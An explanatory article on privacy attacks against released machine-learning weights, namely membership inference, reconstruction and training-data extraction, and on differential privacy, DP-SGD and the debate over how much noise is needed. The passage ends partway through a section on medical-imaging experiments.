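# Recovering training data from released model weights, and whether added noise prevents it

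## What an attacker can look for in released weights, and where noise can be added

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using examples such as hospital records, photographs or web pages. Some developers release the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and inspect every number. Because the weights are computed from the training data, a downloader may be able to work backwards from them to learn whether a particular person's private record was in the training set, or to rebuild private records. As a defence, researchers usually propose adding random noise somewhere between the data and the model's answers. They disagree about whether models need it and how much is enough.

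### How examples leave traces

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical values that encode what a model has learned in training. In the usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the model is on each one (the loss), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the loss. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give a rule for each such step that comes to

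$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_b)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, b for the number of examples in the batch and η for the learning rate, a small constant. Each g is the gradient of the loss on one example, which gives how steeply that loss would rise as each weight increased. Every example in the batch has its own term in the sum, so each one moves the weights a little, and training uses most examples many times. The final weights are usually slightly different from what they would have been without a given record, although they don't store records as rows in a table. The loss also tends to be lower on training examples than on new examples of the same kind, and the simplest attacks use only this difference in loss.

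A developer who discovers a leak after publication can do very little. A distribution site can take the files down, but NTIA points out that people who already have copies can share them. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds no way to roll back all existing copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can patch it or limit the number of queries. Released weights remain exposed to new attacks for as long as copies survive, so any noise meant to protect them must be added before release.

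### What the attacker wants

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. This can be harmful when membership itself reveals something private. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain infection, anyone who can determine that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

The idea comes from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected individuals in pooled DNA by adding up tiny shifts across hundreds of thousands of genetic markers. This worked even when one person supplied under 0.1% of the DNA, and they concluded that published averages do not hide who took part in a study. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning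 Models*, applied the idea to trained models. They first trained imitation models (now often called shadow or reference models) to learn how a model responds to records that were in its training data and records that were not. They could then tell the two apart with over 70% accuracy on a model of Texas hospital discharges.

Reconstruction is a more ambitious attack, in which the attacker tries to produce a training record, or a close copy, without already having it. If a company published a model that recognises its employees, an attacker who reconstructed a training photograph would have a picture of an employee's face. Producing a typical image of a whole class of photographs does not count as reconstruction, because that image need not match any picture in the training set. A fair test also subtracts what the attacker could have guessed without the model.

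Extraction reconstructs training data by getting a generative model, one that produces text or images, to output it. Near and Darais, in a post for the US standards institute NIST titled *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, recall that researchers extracted social security numbers from trained language models. To measure this risk, experimenters plant a canary in the training data, such as a sentence that gives a random four-digit PIN, and then check how far the trained model narrows down the digits. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that an attacker can also extract data using membership inference, by generating a great many candidate texts and keeping the ones that a membership test identifies as training data.

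How much membership disclosure matters in itself is open to dispute. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, think it isn't a serious privacy risk in most scenarios and that researchers use it as a proxy for worse leaks. The commonly cited exception is a dataset of people with a particular disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis. These attacks also don't cover inferences from general patterns the model has learned. If a model learns a real link between a visible trait and a disease, anyone can apply that link to people who were never in the data. Shokri and colleagues set this aside because no useful model could avoid it.

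### The membership game

Researchers study membership inference as a game, in a style taken from cryptography. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of such games, give a version that fits released weights:

1. A referee draws a training set at random and leaves one place open.
2. The referee draws two further records, z₀ and z₁, and flips a fair coin. On heads z₀ takes the open place, on tails z₁ does.
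3. The referee trains the model and hands the attacker the weights, the record z₀, the training algorithm, the size of the training set and access to the population the records came from.
4. The attacker guesses whether z₀ went in.

The attacker's advantage is 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1. It is 0 for blind guessing, which is right half the time, and 1 for a perfect attack.

Step 3 describes white-box access, in which the attacker has the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as with a model on a company's server. An attacker with white-box access can also do everything a black-box attacker can, because they can run the model themselves.

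The game measures the risk to a typical record if z₀ is drawn at random, and the worst-case risk if the attacker chooses it. A sensible attacker would choose an unusual record, such as one so unlike the rest that the model would almost certainly get it wrong unless it had trained on it.

### Why averages mislead

Most attacks compute a score for each record and classify the record as a member if its score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it misclassifies as members. Varying the threshold traces a curve of TPR against FPR. The area under that curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An attack that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

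Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to argue against measuring success by AUC or plain accuracy. Attack A is certain about 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, and A's AUC is only 0.5005, but among 100,000 people A exposes 100 with certainty and B exposes none.

The same thing happens with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs, held out another 25,000, and ran the simple attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership. It was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came largely from identifying non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

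They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Even that can make an attack look more successful than it is. At that rate, an attacker who checks a million people, of whom a thousand were in the training set, will wrongly flag about a thousand outsiders.

### Differential privacy

Each of these measures shows how well one attack works. Differential privacy limits all attacks by limiting how much any single record can affect the result of training.

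Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, explain it with a table of hospital admissions. Call a table of 1,000 patients D, and the same table with one patient's row deleted D′. Two datasets that differ by one record in this way are neighbours. Private training involves chance, so each dataset leads to a spread of possible weights. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

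$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

When ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. If training without the patient gives weights of some particular kind in 10% of runs, training with the patient must give them in between 3.7% and 27.2% of runs. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, but at ε = 0 (with δ still 0) the weights would not depend on the data at all, so the model would be useless.

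The term δ allows for some failure of the privacy guarantee. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record outright with probability δ, or δ × n records on average in a dataset of n. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, that would be ten records. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend a δ far below 1/n. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which most private training uses, the guarantee weakens gradually rather than failing outright.

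Kulynych and Honkela (2026) explain in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* that, in the membership game, the definition is equivalent to requiring TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ for every possible attack (and the same with the two rates swapped), even if the attacker knows every other record. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. At the same FPR, the limit exceeds 100% once ε passes 6.9, so it has no effect. Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep-learning practitioners usually accept ε up to 10.

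Part of that weakness lies in the bookkeeping. An (ε, δ) pair gives a guarantee that many procedures share, including far leakier ones. The alternative measure μ describes the whole trade-off between the two error rates. Imagine that the attacker receives a single number, drawn from a bell curve of unit variance centred on 0 if the record was out and on μ if it was in. A procedure has privacy loss μ if telling member from non-member is at least as hard as telling those two curves apart. In symbols, with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

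$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}) + \mu\big)$$

The first three columns of the table below come from Kulynych and Honkela's conversions. The last column comes from applying the (ε, δ) inequality to the same procedures.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from μ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from (ε, δ) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.48% | 0.74% |
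| 1 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 8% |
| 2 | 10 | 14% | no limit |

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found a starker case in a run of DP-SGD, the standard method of training with noise. At an FPR of 10%, the true upper limit on TPR was 61%, but the limit computed from the (ε, δ) pair alone was 99.95%. They also warn against comparing ε values computed at different δ, since ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. So a large ε may overstate the danger, however capable real attackers are.

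Differential privacy suits published weights because no computation on them can weaken the guarantee, provided it makes no further use of the private data. This property is called invariance to post-processing. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a user who contributes 20 examples, for whom an ε of 2 per example becomes a weaker overall guarantee, with an ε of 40.

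### Where noise can enter

The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity s, the most the released quantity can move when one record changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then μ = s/σ. The classical formula for Gaussian noise, valid for ε below 1, is σ = s√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is nearly ten times the sensitivity. Without a bound on the sensitivity, no one can say what a given amount of noise guarantees.

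*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) marks three spots in and around the training loop where noise can go, and *DP-UTIL* (2021) adds one before the loop and one after it. In the order in which a model comes into being, they are:

- The data. The developer perturbs the records before training starts, which can also protect them from whoever runs the training.
- The objective. A random term goes into the function that training minimises. The proofs for this variant rest on mathematical conditions that neural networks generally do not meet.
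- The training updates. Noise goes into the gradients at every step. A gradient has no natural size limit, so DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length.
- The finished weights. Training runs as normal and the developer adds noise once at the end, a method called output perturbation.
- The outputs. The developer leaves the weights alone and adds noise to each prediction, which is no help once the weights are public, because a downloader can compute the clean prediction.

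Researchers and developers fall roughly into four camps on whether and where to add noise. The first holds that only calibrated noise during training protects released weights, because only a proven limit covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The second also wants noise during training, but thinks a small amount is enough against attackers with realistic knowledge, even if the resulting ε is too large to prove much. The third argues that attacks on well-trained models seldom reveal anything harmful, so most releases need no noise. The fourth would train the model normally and then add noise to the finished weights, in proportion to how much one record could have changed them.

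## The view that only calibrated noise during training protects

The strictest of the four positions is that only a mathematical limit on all possible attacks is good enough, because nobody can recall published weights. The practical way to get such a limit for a neural network is to add a calculated amount of noise during training. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that anyone who proposes another way of estimating privacy risk should either express it in terms of differential privacy or explain why they can't.

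Cyffers points to the history of anonymised data. Organisations used to strip names and account numbers from their records and publish the rest, which looked safe until someone thought of an attack. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census, and other researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix viewing histories to public profiles on a film website.

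### How DP-SGD works

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave DP-SGD its standard form. They had in mind models stored on phones, where a hostile user might inspect the weights. They assumed an attacker who has the weights, knows exactly how training worked and may even control every other training record. They rejected the idea of adding noise only to the finished weights, because they had no useful limit on how far one record can move the weights of a neural network, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Instead they limited each record's influence at every step:

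1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training records enters it independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately. Ordinary training needs only their sum.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.6 stays as it is.
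4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, L = qN, and move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and repeat.

With ḡ for a clipped gradient and b for the number of records in the batch, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{L}\Big(\bar g_1 + \dots + \bar g_b + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

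Clipping fixes the sensitivity at C, meaning that adding or removing one record, however strange, changes the sum by at most C. The developer can then calibrate the noise by choosing σ to reach a particular ε.

Patterns that many records share survive the clipping and noise. If a thousand gradients clipped to length C point roughly the same way, their sum is close to 1,000C, while the noise in that direction is around σC. A single record contributes at most C, which is a quarter of the noise if σ is 4.

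### Adding up the privacy loss

One step reveals very little, but training takes thousands of steps and uses most records many times. The simplest upper bound on the total privacy loss is the sum of every step's ε and δ, but it is usually very pessimistic.

One reason is that a record is absent from most batches. If q is 0.01, it takes part in about one step in a hundred, and the attacker doesn't know which steps. The other reason is that an attacker who pools many steps also pools their noise. Over T steps, the trace of a record that is always present grows in proportion to T, but the accumulated noise grows in proportion to √T, so the trace becomes only √T times as clear. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by proving that, without random sampling, T steps reveal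 no more about membership than a single step with √T times the sensitivity.

Abadi and colleagues' own bookkeeping method, the moments accountant, takes advantage of both effects. For any result o of a step, define the privacy loss as

$$c(o) = \log\frac{\Pr[o \mid \text{record in}]}{\Pr[o \mid \text{record out}]}$$

A large value means that o is strong evidence that the record was there. Since o depends on random noise, so does the loss. For a range of positive numbers λ, the accountant computes α(λ), the logarithm of the average of exp(λc), in the worst case over all neighbouring datasets. Adding the α(λ) of all the steps gives an upper limit for the whole run, and the final conversion is

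$$\delta = \min_\lambda \exp\big(\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\big)$$

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, in which training uses each record about a hundred times. Adding up the ε of each step would give a total in the hundreds. The best general theorem at the time gave 9.34, and the moments accountant gives 1.26. All three totals apply to the same training run and the same weights, and they differ only because the proof improved. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, note that a decade of research has produced no algorithm with a better trade-off between proven privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD, and that privacy audits have come within about 30% of DP-SGD's proven ε.

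The proof covers only the procedure it describes, and real training often departs from it. Abadi and colleagues formed batches by shuffling the data and cutting it into groups, although their analysis assumes that each record enters a batch independently. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that many academic papers don't apply differential privacy rigorously. For example, a developer may build the tokenizer (which splits text into units) from the private data, or test many training settings on it, without counting either towards ε.

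### Why a new attack can't weaken the guarantee

A membership attack, however elaborate, uses the weights to calculate an answer of "member" or "non-member". The possible weights that lead to "member" form a set S. Differential privacy limits the probability that the weights fall in S for every possible set S, so it covers every such attack, including ones not yet invented.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves this more generally. If a second result depends on the private data only through a first result, no test on the second can reach a combination of error rates that was impossible with the first. The limit therefore still holds if a downloader fine-tunes the weights on other data, compresses them, merges them with another model or compares them with everything they know about the people involved. The proof for DP-SGD holds even if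 the attacker sees the weights after every step, so it also covers an attacker who sees only the finished weights.

The guarantee also holds after a second release, though it weakens predictably. If a developer publishes two models trained on the same records, each with ε = 1, the simplest rule gives ε = 2 for the pair. Some older methods have no such rule. Cyffers gives the example of k-anonymity, which requires every published row to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Applying it twice to the same data can make individuals identifiable. Having a rule for combining releases is a practical advantage for a company that releases a new version of its model every few months.

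### What a given ε allows an attacker to do

The limit on membership inference given earlier, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, comes straight from the definition of differential privacy. The true-positive rate is the probability that training with the record gives weights in S, and the false-positive rate is the probability that training without it does. The definition also applies with the datasets swapped and with the weights outside S, where the attacker says "non-member". That gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

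$$\mathrm{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \delta)$$

An attack must satisfy both, so the lower limit applies. Here are the limits for an attacker who wrongly accuses one non-member in a thousand, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| ε | First limit | Second limit | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 63.2% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 86.5% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 99.75% | 40% |
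| 8 | 298% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the attacker might find 9,997 of every 10,000 members, so the guarantee is almost worthless against this kind of attack.

Limits computed from ε and δ alone can overstate the danger, as in the earlier comparison with μ. Mahloujifar and colleagues analysed the noise of DP-SGD directly. For a setting with ε = 4, they showed that the attacker's advantage is at most about 0.36, whereas earlier work that started from ε could only limit it to 0.97. An attacker guessing whether a record was added or left out would therefore be right at most 68% of the time, compared with 98.5% under the earlier limit. If the attacker must tell which of two records filled a place in the training set, the 0.36 limit doubles to 0.72. Anyone who wants real assurance from the proof therefore needs either an ε in the low single digits or a direct calculation like this one.

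### From membership to reconstruction

An attacker who could reliably rebuild a record could also tell whether it was in the training set, by running the reconstruction and checking whether the record appeared. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore call membership the "most significant bit" of information about a record, meaning that if an attacker can't learn it, more ambitious attacks will fail too.

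The inequality makes this exact. Let S now be the set of weights from which some attack produces one particular record. Then

$$\Pr[\text{rebuilt} \mid \text{record in}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{rebuilt} \mid \text{record out}] + \delta$$

The probability on the right is the attacker's chance of producing the record from general knowledge and luck. For a random nine-digit number, that chance is one in a billion. Even with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, training on the number raises it to at most about 1.3 in 100,000, and most of that comes from δ. For a random four-digit PIN, the chance starts at one in 10,000, and the same guarantee allows it to rise to about 30%. So an ε that is too large to hide membership can still protect a long random secret, but it doesn't protect a short one.

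### Why careful training may not be enough

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to think that, for much real data, no model, however well trained, can learn general patterns and nothing about individuals without losing accuracy.

Photographs of birds, for instance, fall into many subgroups by species, pose and setting. A few of these subgroups are common, but most are rare, and a training set may contain only one example of a rare one. Often nothing else in the data indicates the right label for that example, so the model has to memorise it to label similar photographs correctly later. Some of these single examples are oddities that will never recur, and memorising them is useless. Others come from subgroups that make up roughly 1/n of the population, where n is the size of the training set, and these will appear again. One example isn't enough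 for a training procedure to distinguish the two kinds, so it has to memorise the oddities in order to learn the useful examples.

Feldman defines how far a model h memorises the label y of an example x as

$$\mathrm{mem} = \Pr[h(x)=y \mid \text{trained with it}] - \Pr[h(x)=y \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

This is also the success of a simple membership attack on that example, in which the attacker says "member" whenever the model gives the right label. The first probability is the attack's true-positive rate and the second is its false-positive rate. A strongly memorised label therefore reveals that the example was in the training set.

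A model that doesn't memorise can be much less accurate. Feldman takes 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subgroups, with the second most common subgroup half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is around 15% with ten classes.

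Some experiments support the theory. In follow-up work, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that image classifiers became significantly less accurate without the examples they had memorised. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much worse at classifying the test image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check this on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help models deal with new combinations of features. But according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. The theory is also about memorising labels, and memorising that a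 photograph shows a heron takes much less information than storing the photograph.

If Feldman is right, good training won't eliminate the leaks, because on long-tailed data the most accurate models memorise rare examples. But the same theorem implies that differential privacy reduces accuracy, mostly on rare cases. When ten labels are equally likely and ε is 1, a differentially private model can get a one-off example right at most about 27% of the time.

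### Planted secrets

Feldman's argument concerns information that helps the model, but in *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied information that doesn't help at all. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the combined text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model filled in the rest.

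To measure this, they planted a random nine-digit number and ranked all billion possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. They defined exposure as

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted one})$$

A number that the model hasn't memorised typically has an exposure of about 1. A number that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, and the researchers' search method could recover numbers from the model at around that exposure.

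They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting:

- Early stopping means ending training before the model starts to do worse on new text. In a run on a small part of the data, exposure was highest at the tenth pass, which was also when the model did best on new text. A developer who stopped at the ideal moment would have published the secret.
- Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had no effect on exposure.
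- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no statistically significant difference at any rate that left the model accurate.
- Quantisation, which here meant rounding each finished weight to one of 256 values, left the number recoverable, even though the rounded model took up less space than a compressed copy of the training text.

Filtering out secrets before training helps, but filters miss secrets that contain typing errors or appear in unfamiliar formats. Models also leaked real secrets, not only artificial ones. The researchers trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and recovered three credit card and social security numbers.

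DP-SGD prevented the leak. The ordinary model had an exposure of 31. Seven differentially private versions had exposures between about 1 and 4, too low to recover the number, though all of them predicted text less well. This result only partly supports the strict view, because exposure stayed low even when ε was a billion, which guarantees nothing. The experiment is good evidence that clipping and noise work against this attack, but it doesn't show that a small ε is necessary.

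The amount of training data matters too. The same researchers planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's email-completion system, which was trained on billions of word sequences. They found no sign of memorisation when a canary was as rare as one in a billion, and even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only 10. The small models were trained on far less text, and their secret appeared in it many times.

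### When one record is the wrong unit

A guarantee for each record protects a person only if their secret is in one record. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that this is seldom true of ordinary language. In one example, Alice texts her friends Bob and Charlie about her divorce, and Bob then texts Charlie about it. Deleting everything Alice wrote would still leave her secret in Bob's messages. Other secrets belong to whole groups, such as a company credit card number that a hundred employees share. Differential privacy hides whether the model trained on any one of these messages, but the model can still learn what they have in common.

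One reply is user-level protection, which treats everything a user contributed, rather than each message, as one "record", so it doesn't matter how often Alice repeats herself. But Bob is a different user, so Alice's record doesn't include his messages about her divorce.

Group privacy deals with this in part. A procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record automatically gives a weaker guarantee for any k records together, with

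$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = k\,e^{k\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

Suppose training protects each user with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If three people mention a secret, ε for the three together is 3, and an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect their combined presence at most about 2% of the time. If eight people mention it, ε is 8 and δ grows to 0.24, which leaves hardly any guarantee. The developer can protect larger groups by choosing a much smaller ε and δ for each user, but this requires more noise.

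An experiment in *Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) shows the same gradual weakening. A differentially private language model trained on data containing planted random phrases, and the number of copies varied between runs. The model began to favour the planted phrases over random alternatives somewhere between 9 and 15 copies. With fewer copies, it treated them much like phrases it had never seen.

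The developer can also reduce k by removing duplicates before training. Ponomareva and colleagues describe deduplication as an effective way to reduce memorisation, although it provides no guarantee of its own. It works best on copied text, such as a web page that appears on hundreds of sites, and helps much less when Bob describes Alice's divorce in his own words.

So the replies work for copied text and for secrets that a few people share, but not for secrets that many people discuss. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers meant for the public. Cyffers accepts that no measure of privacy, including ε, can capture everything about who may share what with whom, and argues that people should interpret ε in context. The objection is much weaker for a hospital table with one row per patient, because protecting a row there means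 protecting a person.

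## The view that light noise is enough against realistic attackers

Supporters of the second position believe that noise far too weak to give a meaningful ε still stops practical attacks. On this view, a small ε reduces accuracy and mostly protects against an attacker who doesn't exist. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, call it negligent to train on sensitive data without differential privacy, but in their tests an ε of one billion was enough to stop realistic attacks.

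The social security number that Carlini and colleagues planted also stayed hidden at an ε of a billion. Lowy, Li and colleagues (*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, 2024) note that companies often deploy models with an ε of 7 or more. They say that real attacks on such models do badly, although the theory would let an attacker be right 99.9% of the time.

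### An attacker who knows everything else

Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who already has every other record. Suppose a company publishes the sum of 1,000 salaries. An attacker who knows 999 of them can subtract to get the last one exactly, so only added noise can protect it. An attacker who knows only the general spread of salaries can infer much less about any one person's pay, because the total of the other 999 has a standard deviation about 32 times that of a single salary. That uncertainty hides the person's salary in the same way added noise would.

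A training update is also a sum of the gradients in a batch, and someone who downloads a hospital's model is unlikely to have all the other patients' records. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) consider two further assumptions too pessimistic, namely that the attacker may choose or poison the training data, and that the protected record may be anything, including one that would never occur in the population. They argue that in finance and healthcare, the data often comes from real events and only a few trusted staff can add to it.

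### Guarantees against a less informed attacker

Lowy and colleagues turn this into a definition, practical membership privacy. The attacker knows a pool of 2n records and knows that the developer picked n of them at random for training, but not which. For every record x in the pool and every set S of possible results, the definition requires

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S \mid x\in D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D)\in S \mid x\notin D] + \delta$$

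and the same with the two sides swapped. This looks like ordinary differential privacy, but the probabilities now average over the choice of the other records as well as over the randomness of training. If δ = 0, the attacker guesses membership correctly at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) of the time.

The practical ε can be far smaller than the ordinary one. Lowy and colleagues studied the exponential mechanism, which picks one answer from a list at random, favouring answers that fit the data well. For some pools, an ordinary ε of 7.5 corresponded to a practical ε of 0.1, which limits the attacker to 52.5% accuracy.

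In one simulation with bell-curve data, most of the improvement came from data that was easier to protect than the worst case, and the rest came from the attacker's uncertainty. The ordinary ε was about 28.5. It fell to 5 when Lowy and colleagues considered only datasets from the actual pool, with the attacker still knowing every other record, and to 2.14 when they also accounted for the attacker's uncertainty. At 2.14, the attacker may still be right up to 89% of the time.

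These simulations are much simpler than a neural network. Those for the exponential mechanism used pools of 12 records, because the computation grows exponentially with n. A procedure can also satisfy the new definition without having a finite ε under ordinary differential privacy. Lowy and colleagues don't propose the definition as a replacement for differential privacy, since an attacker's uncertainty may shrink as more information comes out, and the privacy losses of successive releases no longer add up in the usual way. This is a serious problem for published weights, because an attacker can keep a copy until the missing information becomes available.

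Leemann and colleagues get closer to real training. They keep the μ curve but apply it to a weaker attacker, who knows the population and the model but has no access to the training set, and who tests records drawn from that population. Their attacker does see the average gradient of every batch, which is more than a downloader gets. For one step of ordinary training with no added noise, a batch of n records and d trainable weights, their result for a typical record is roughly

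$$\mu_{\text{step}} \approx \sqrt{d/n}$$

A larger batch hides each record better, while more weights give the attacker more places to look for it. In the full formula, added noise has the same effect as a larger batch. In one experiment, fine-tuning only the last layer of an image classifier, with 650 weights, required no added noise for any target μ above 0.86 over the whole run. At that μ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds at most about 1.3% of members.

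Under the same formula, the guarantee weakens quickly as models grow. With a million trainable weights and batches of 1,000, μ is about 32 for a single step, which is too high for the guarantee to mean anything. The guarantee is also weaker for records with unusual gradients. Leemann and colleagues accept that, unless the gradients are restricted, there may always be a record unusual enough to shift the average visibly. Relying on other people's data to hide a record has therefore not yet produced a useful privacy proof for large models.

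### Protecting the content of a record

Another way to weaken the attacker is to give them a harder goal without reducing what they know. Reconstructing a photograph can mean recovering millions of bits of information, whereas membership is a single bit. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) kept the attacker who knows every other record and sees every noisy gradient, but required them to reconstruct the missing record. The attacker has a shortlist of equally likely candidates and must identify the one the developer used. With ten candidates, a blind guess succeeds with probability κ = 1/10.

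Their upper limit on success is the highest probability that any event can have with the record in the training set, if that event has a probability of at most κ without it. They compute it from DP-SGD's own settings (the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q and the number of steps T) without going through ε:

1. Draw a large number of noise sequences, each with T independent normal values of standard deviation σ. These represent training without the record.
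2. For each sequence, calculate how many times likelier it would be if the record had taken part in each step with probability q, adding 1 to the value whenever it did.
3. Keep the fraction κ of sequences with the highest ratios, add up those ratios and divide by the total number of sequences.

If every record takes part in every step, this reduces to the earlier formula for μ, with κ in place of the false-positive rate:

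$$\Pr[\text{correct candidate}] \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \sqrt{T}/\sigma\big)$$

If μ, here √T/σ, equals 1, ε is about 4.4. An attacker choosing among ten candidates then has at most a 39% chance of being right, up from 10% for a blind guess. For a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 candidates, the limit is 0.33%, up from 0.01%.

Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to test whether the limit was too cautious. It subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy update, measures how well each candidate's gradient lines up with what remains, and picks the candidate with the highest total. On a classifier of small photographs, its success rate came very close to the limit, so the limit could not be made much lower for an attacker this well informed.

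They then held ε at 4 and varied the other settings over 100 steps of training on handwritten digits, again with ten candidates. When each record had a 1% chance of entering a batch, the limit was about 20% and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. With a 99% chance, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Both runs had the same ε and δ, but the second was about twice as vulnerable. A developer who cares mainly about reconstruction should therefore calculate this limit directly.

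Without a shortlist, the attacker did far worse. Hayes and colleagues tried to rebuild images from the gradients alone, and the attack began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for photographs. An earlier attack that used only the finished weights failed at any reasonable level of privacy. These results favour light noise, though they show only how well these attacks worked. Attackers also often have a shortlist. As Hayes and colleagues point out, someone may want only the four digits on a car's number plate.

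### Medical images at an ε of a billion

Ziller and colleagues took the argument about realistic attackers furthest. They trained models on three medical datasets: RadImageNet, with over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images; HAM10000, with about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions; and MSD Liver, with only 131 CT scans, on which the model must outline the liver and any tumour. For each dataset, they compared the results of an actual attack with a theoretical limit for an all-knowing attacker, who already has the target image and only needs to match it.

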